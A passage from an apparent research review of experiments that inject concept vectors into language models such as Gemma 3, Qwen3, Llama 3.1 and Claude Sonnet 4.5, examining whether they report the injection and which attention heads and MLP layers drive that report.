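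Gemma was much less reliable about where the concept came from. With a plain grey image and an injection at strength 0.2 (a fifth of the activation's length), it listed the injected concept as a visible object in 22.7% of trials. At strength 0.4, this rose to 51%. The prompt included a sentence explaining that an injected thought is separate from the image. Without this sentence, Gemma correctly named the concept as a thought, and not as something it saw, in only 10.0% of trials, down from 34.7%. Reports of the concept as visible rose to 65%. The injection was the same with both prompts, so the failures can't all be failures to represent the concept.

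Another model, InternVL3.5-8B, made the opposite mistake. With nothing injected, it reported an injected thought for all 150 pictures of objects, often naming an association such as "ripe" for an apple. It reported none for the grey image. As with the obsessive passage, ordinary input activated a concept and the model called it an injection. Gemma almost never made this mistake with the standard prompt, but often did with another wording, described earlier.

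The position of the injection also mattered. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues made visual concept vectors from Gemma's activations on pictures and added them at the image positions. At layer 21 and strength 0.2, Gemma reported the concept as visible in 46.7% of trials and never reported an injection. Random vectors added at the same positions at strength 0.8 led Gemma to report an injection in 46.0% of trials, but no particular concept. Concept vectors made from text had a similar effect at these positions at high strength, with an injection reported in 50% of trials.

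So Gemma can report a disturbance without a recognisable concept, even though it reported none of the 150 random vectors at the answer positions. One explanation is that it reports an anomaly at an image position only when the activations there don't resemble something it could be seeing. A visual "pizza" vector looks like evidence of a pizza, unlike a random vector or one made from text. But the random vectors were four times as strong as the visual ones in this comparison, so their strength may also have contributed to the difference. At layer 5 and strength 0.4, Gemma still reported no injections of visual vectors, and it described 62% of the concepts as visible.

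The same thing happened when nobody mentioned injected thoughts. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked Gemma to caption 108 photographs, each time injecting a visual vector for an object that was not in the photograph. Gemma mentioned the absent object in 87% of captions with the injection and in none without it.

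## September 2026: attention heads that control and locate the report

When researchers inject a concept into an image, or anywhere else before the answer, only attention can carry information about it to the position where the model replies. Zou and colleagues searched for the attention heads that do this, using a task whose replies can be scored without a language model.

### One altered position out of ten

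Zou and colleagues give the model a prompt that lists ten labelled words, such as "TOKEN 5: suppress". They tell it that a researcher may have added a concept vector at one of the words, and ask for the label of the affected word or "none". The text is the same with and without an injection. The model's answer is whichever of the eleven permitted answers has the highest logit at the first token of the reply, so the model can't draw on anything it has already written. The labels are digits, letters or number words, each in normal and shuffled order, and the table gives averages over these six versions.

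| Model | Injected word named correctly | Any word named after an injection | "None" when nothing was injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 62.3% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 74.7% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 76.2% | 87.8% |

When they named a word after an injection, Qwen and Gemma were right about 87% of the time and Llama about 59%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten words. But false reports were much more common than in Lindsey's experiment. Without an injection, Llama answered "none" to only 4 of 30 prompts with shuffled digits, and Gemma answered "none" to 15 of 30 with shuffled number words.

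For each model, Zou and colleagues chose the injection layer and strength that gave the highest accuracy. The injected vectors were three to six times as long as the activations they were added to, and were added after the first layer in Llama and Gemma and after the fourth in Qwen. Zou and colleagues then searched each model's English vocabulary and kept the 300 concepts that the model located best. A vector taken after the first layer can contain only what a single layer has moved from the word "bread" to the end of the prompt, so it is hardly a developed representation of bread. The accuracies therefore can't be compared with detection rates from studies that injected concepts in the middle of a model.

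Random directions of the same length had no effect. With ordered digits, Gemma named a word in 4.6% of trials with a random vector and 6.7% of trials without one, and the other two models showed no notable increase either. This is strong evidence against the normalisation shortcut, because a random vector five times as long as the activation shrinks every reading of the original word to about a fifth of its size, yet Gemma still answered "none".

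Zou and colleagues conclude that the models respond to what was injected, not just to the presence of an injection. However, they selected the concepts for success, but not the random directions. They also tested 100 less successful concepts, from the bottom tenth of 3,000 words that had passed a first screening. Qwen located these 1.7% of the time and random directions 0.8% of the time, and the words that failed the first screening presumably did no better. In Qwen, the contrast may therefore be between a few hundred directions that happen to work and nearly all others, whether or not they represent a concept. Gemma located 18.3% of the less successful concepts and none of the random directions, so concepts seem to have an advantage in that model.

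In another control, Zou and colleagues injected nothing and replaced one of the ten words with the concept word. The models picked out the new word in 1% to 11% of trials, about as often as they picked out a random replacement. Evidently, a word that differs from the rest of the list is not enough to make the models pick it out.

### Gate heads and router heads

To find heads that affect whether the model names any word, Zou and colleagues copied head outputs between runs with and without an injection, always at the last position of the prompt. They trained masks to choose which heads to copy, rather than testing heads one at a time. Each mask had to select exactly 32 heads, about 3% to 4% of the model's total, from a range of middle layers. They trained one mask to make the model name a word when nothing was injected, using head outputs from a run with an injection. They trained another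 to make it answer "none" after an injection, using outputs from a run without one. They call the selected heads gate heads.

| Model | "None" after an injection: normally → with gate heads reset | A word named without an injection: normally → with gate heads from an injected run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 37.7% → 81.5% | 10.6% → 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% → 60.7% | 37.2% → 69.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% → 80.7% | 12.2% → 62.6% |

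Resetting the gate heads moved the rate of "none" answers at least 85% of the way to its level without an injection. Training selected the heads for this effect, but the effect also held for concepts and word lists not used in training, and for the five versions of the labels other than ordered digits. The two separately trained masks shared 16 to 18 heads in each model, compared with about 5 expected by chance in Qwen and 8 in the others. But trained masks did not clearly outperform random sets of heads from the same layers until they contained somewhere between 16 and 32 heads, so the signal seems to be spread over many heads.

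The word the model names depends on far fewer heads. This time Zou and colleagues replaced heads one at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. Replacing most heads made no difference. The largest drops came from one head in Llama and two each in Qwen and Gemma. In each model, these heads are in a single layer just after the range searched for gate heads. In that layer, activations at the last position suddenly separate into ten clusters, one for each injected word.

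These router heads attend more to the token just after the injected word than to the word itself, so earlier layers must already have moved the trace forward one position. When Zou and colleagues forced the router heads to attend to the token after a different word, Qwen named that word in 63% of trials and Llama in 70%, and both rarely named the injected word. The effect was weaker in Gemma, which named the other word in 36% of trials and the injected word in 28%.

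The researchers then took the heads' outputs from two runs with injections at different words. In a third run without an injection, they set the gate heads to their outputs from one of these runs and the router heads to their outputs from the other. The models named the word from the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials and the word from the gate heads' run in 3% to 5%. So the gate heads carry a signal that something was injected, but have little effect on which word the models name.

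Router heads had little effect without the gate heads. Replacing their outputs with those from an injected run raised Qwen's rate of naming a word only from 10.6% to 14.1% and did not raise Gemma's. In runs with an injection, resetting the gate heads while the router heads still carried the location raised the rate of "none" answers from 24–38% to 54–76%. The two groups' roles are not completely separate, because adding the router heads' outputs to those of the gate heads raised Gemma's rate of naming a word from 43% to 62%.

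The arrangement resembles the single-layer detector described earlier, whose output signals an anomaly without identifying it. Zou and colleagues also see the result as indirect evidence for Lindsey's fourth criterion, since the trace of an injection does not translate directly into a label. But a default answer of "none" that any clear candidate overrides would produce the same behavior, much like the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If the gate heads had the same effect when the model was asked which word is the most abstract, they would not be specific to injections.

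### Why some concepts are easier to locate

Zou and colleagues compared 100 concepts that the models located well with the 100 they located less well. Every injected vector had the same length relative to the activation, so the difference had to come from how the models processed the vectors.

A head's attention to position $t$ depends on a score, $s_t = K_t\cdot q/\sqrt{d_h}$, where $q$ is the query at the last position, $K_t$ is the key at position $t$ and $d_h$ is their dimension. With superscripts 0 and $I$ for runs without and with the injection, the score changes by

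$$\Delta s_t = \frac{\Delta K_t\cdot q^{I} + K_t^{0}\cdot\Delta q}{\sqrt{d_h}}.$$

The first term comes from the changed keys and the second from the changed query. In all three models, removing the first term from the gate heads reduced accuracy more than removing the second, so the analysis focuses on the keys.

A change in a key affects the score only to the extent that it points along the query. If the query is (2, 0), a key change of (3, 1) adds 6 to the dot product, while an equally long change of (1, 3) adds only 2. To separate size from alignment in the real models, Zou and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which breaks the key changes into components that each have a size and a direction. The table compares the largest component for the two groups of concepts.

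| Model | Accuracy, better and worse concepts | Ratio of sizes | Ratio of alignment with the query | Ratio of score changes at the injected word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 48.3% and 1.7% | 1.22 | 1.80 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.3% and 21.0% | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.7% and 18.3% | 1.14 | 1.55 | 2.3 |

The better concepts produced only slightly larger changes, but the queries picked those changes up more strongly. The score changes differ more than size and alignment alone would predict, because the better concepts also affected the right position more consistently. (Strictly, the scores come from the token after the injected word.)

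The information that the heads copied showed the same pattern: its size differed by a factor of at most 1.22, and its alignment by a factor of up to 3.85. When Zou and colleagues removed the five largest components of this information from the gate heads' outputs, accuracy on the better concepts fell from 48% to 5% in Qwen and from 84% to 14% in Gemma, but only from 69% to 57% in Llama.

These removals show that the components matter for the answer, but not that alignment is why some concepts do better, since nobody changed the alignment itself. The choice of heads may also exaggerate the difference. Zou and colleagues selected the gate heads using concepts that the models located well, which favours heads whose queries match such concepts.

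Even so, the analysis suggests how a detector could cover only some directions, as Lindsey proposed. For a given prompt, each head has one query at the last position, so changes in the keys can affect the scores of 32 heads along at most 32 directions in the activations that these heads read. A change perpendicular to all of these directions does not affect the scores, however large it is. A random vector would have only a small component along any of them. The number of queries sets this limit, not the number of neurons in a layer. The queries also depend on the prompt, so the wording of a question could influence which injections a model notices.

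But the gate heads do not read the injected vector directly, because at least a dozen layers process it first. MLP layers at the injected position could have turned some concept vectors, but not others, into a common anomaly signal, and the heads' queries might match that signal. Zou and colleagues did not examine the MLP layers, so the alignment they measured may reflect which concepts an earlier detector covers rather than which directions the heads cover.

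### Comparison with the MLP circuit in Gemma 3 27B

These results seem to conflict with *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, in which no attention layer made much difference to detection and the layer 45 MLP mattered most. Despite the similar names, the gate features in that study are MLP features that promote "No", while gate heads are attention heads whose outputs after an injection make a report more likely. Several differences between the experiments could explain the apparent conflict.

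One difference is the number of injected positions. In Gemma 3 27B, these included the position where the model gave its answer. In the ten-word task they did not, so the model needed attention.

The number of injected positions also affects attention. Raising a position's score by 2 multiplies its weight by $e^2$, or about 7.4, but the head then rescales all its weights to add up to one. Suppose a head gives 5% of its attention to each of ten words and the remaining 50% to the rest of the prompt. Raising one word's score by 2 increases its weight to 28%, but raising all ten scores by 2 increases each weight to only 8.8%. If every score in the prompt rose by 2, the weights would not change. A single altered word therefore attracts attention much more easily than an injection that covers the whole question and the reply, as in Lindsey's design.

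The studies also tested attention differently. Macar and colleagues examined heads and attention layers one at a time, whereas each mask in Gemma 3 12B selected heads from seven or eight layers, at most seven per layer. Removing one layer would therefore have left most of the group in place. Router heads do show up in individual tests, but they matter for locating an injection, which Lindsey's question does not require.

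Depth may have contributed too. The gate heads in Gemma 3 12B are between 44% and 58% of the way through the model. If Gemma 3 27B has similar heads at the same relative depth, they come before layer 37, where Macar and colleagues usually injected the concept, so the injection could not have affected them in the same pass. Depth can't be the whole explanation, because attention layers also had little effect when the injection was at layer 29.

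The findings would be compatible if MLP layers responded to a vector wherever researchers inject it and attention heads relayed the result when the model answers at another position. Nobody has tested this by removing MLP layers in the ten-word task or by removing a whole group of heads from Gemma 3 27B while asking Lindsey's question.

### Representations that a model can put into words

A study from July 2026 offers another reason why models might respond to some directions and not others. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that represent what a model is ready to say. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream affects the final layer, at the same position and later ones, and averaged over positions and a thousand texts:

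$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

Combining this matrix with the model's final projection onto the vocabulary gives one direction per token. Adding a token's direction at layer $\ell$ makes the model more likely, on average, to output that token now or later. The logit lens is similar but omits the correction $J_\ell$, so it is less reliable in earlier layers.

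Gurnee and colleagues used Lindsey's recipe to make concept vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5, then split each vector into the closest match they could build from 16 of these word directions and a remainder. The match typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. But when the researchers scaled both parts to the same length and injected each into the user's message, the model named the concept far more often with the match than with the remainder. The remainder rarely worked even at several times the strength, and it had almost no effect when the researchers also stopped it from activating the concept's word directions in later layers.

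This experiment mainly tests how Sonnet names an injected concept. The researchers checked which word Sonnet would give after the reply had already claimed to detect an injected thought, so the other 93% of a concept vector could still matter for whether a model notices an injection. Without an injection, Sonnet's most likely word was "elephant", which was already among its most active word directions while it was reading the question. Default guesses in other models may have the same origin, including those of the helpful-only version of Opus 4, which often falsely reported elephants.

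Another of their experiments suggests that noticing an irregularity may not depend on word directions. Sonnet read passages in one language and answered questions about them while the researchers swapped the direction for that language's name with the direction for another's, such as "Spanish" with "French". The swap changed which language Sonnet named but had almost no effect on whether it noticed a foreign sentence in the passage. However, the experiment used only eight passages, and the irregularity was in the text rather than in the activations.

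Attention heads also affect whether the model names the injected concept. Gurnee and colleagues used the model's weights to find heads that copy word directions strongly and faithfully from one position to another. Removing the top 1% of middle-layer heads by this measure reduced the rate at which Sonnet named the concept from 54% to 9%. Removing random heads from the same layers did not reduce it. As with the gate heads, the effect came from removing the heads as a group.

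Gurnee and colleagues also found that in the middle of the model, MLP layers amplify word directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. This could help explain why models rarely report random vectors, even if they have no selective detector. The measurement is approximate because the researchers fed each direction to the MLP layer without the activations that normally accompany it.

Experiments on Gemma 3 27B provide some evidence on whether concepts that are easier to put into words are also easier to notice. Macar and colleagues measured how strongly each of 419 concept vectors promotes its own word under the logit lens. This correlated at 0.605 with the vector's projection onto the direction $d$, which partly predicts detection. But they tested and ruled out alignment with the output vocabulary as an explanation for detection itself. Being easy to put into words therefore probably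 helps a model name an injected concept more than it helps the model notice the injection.
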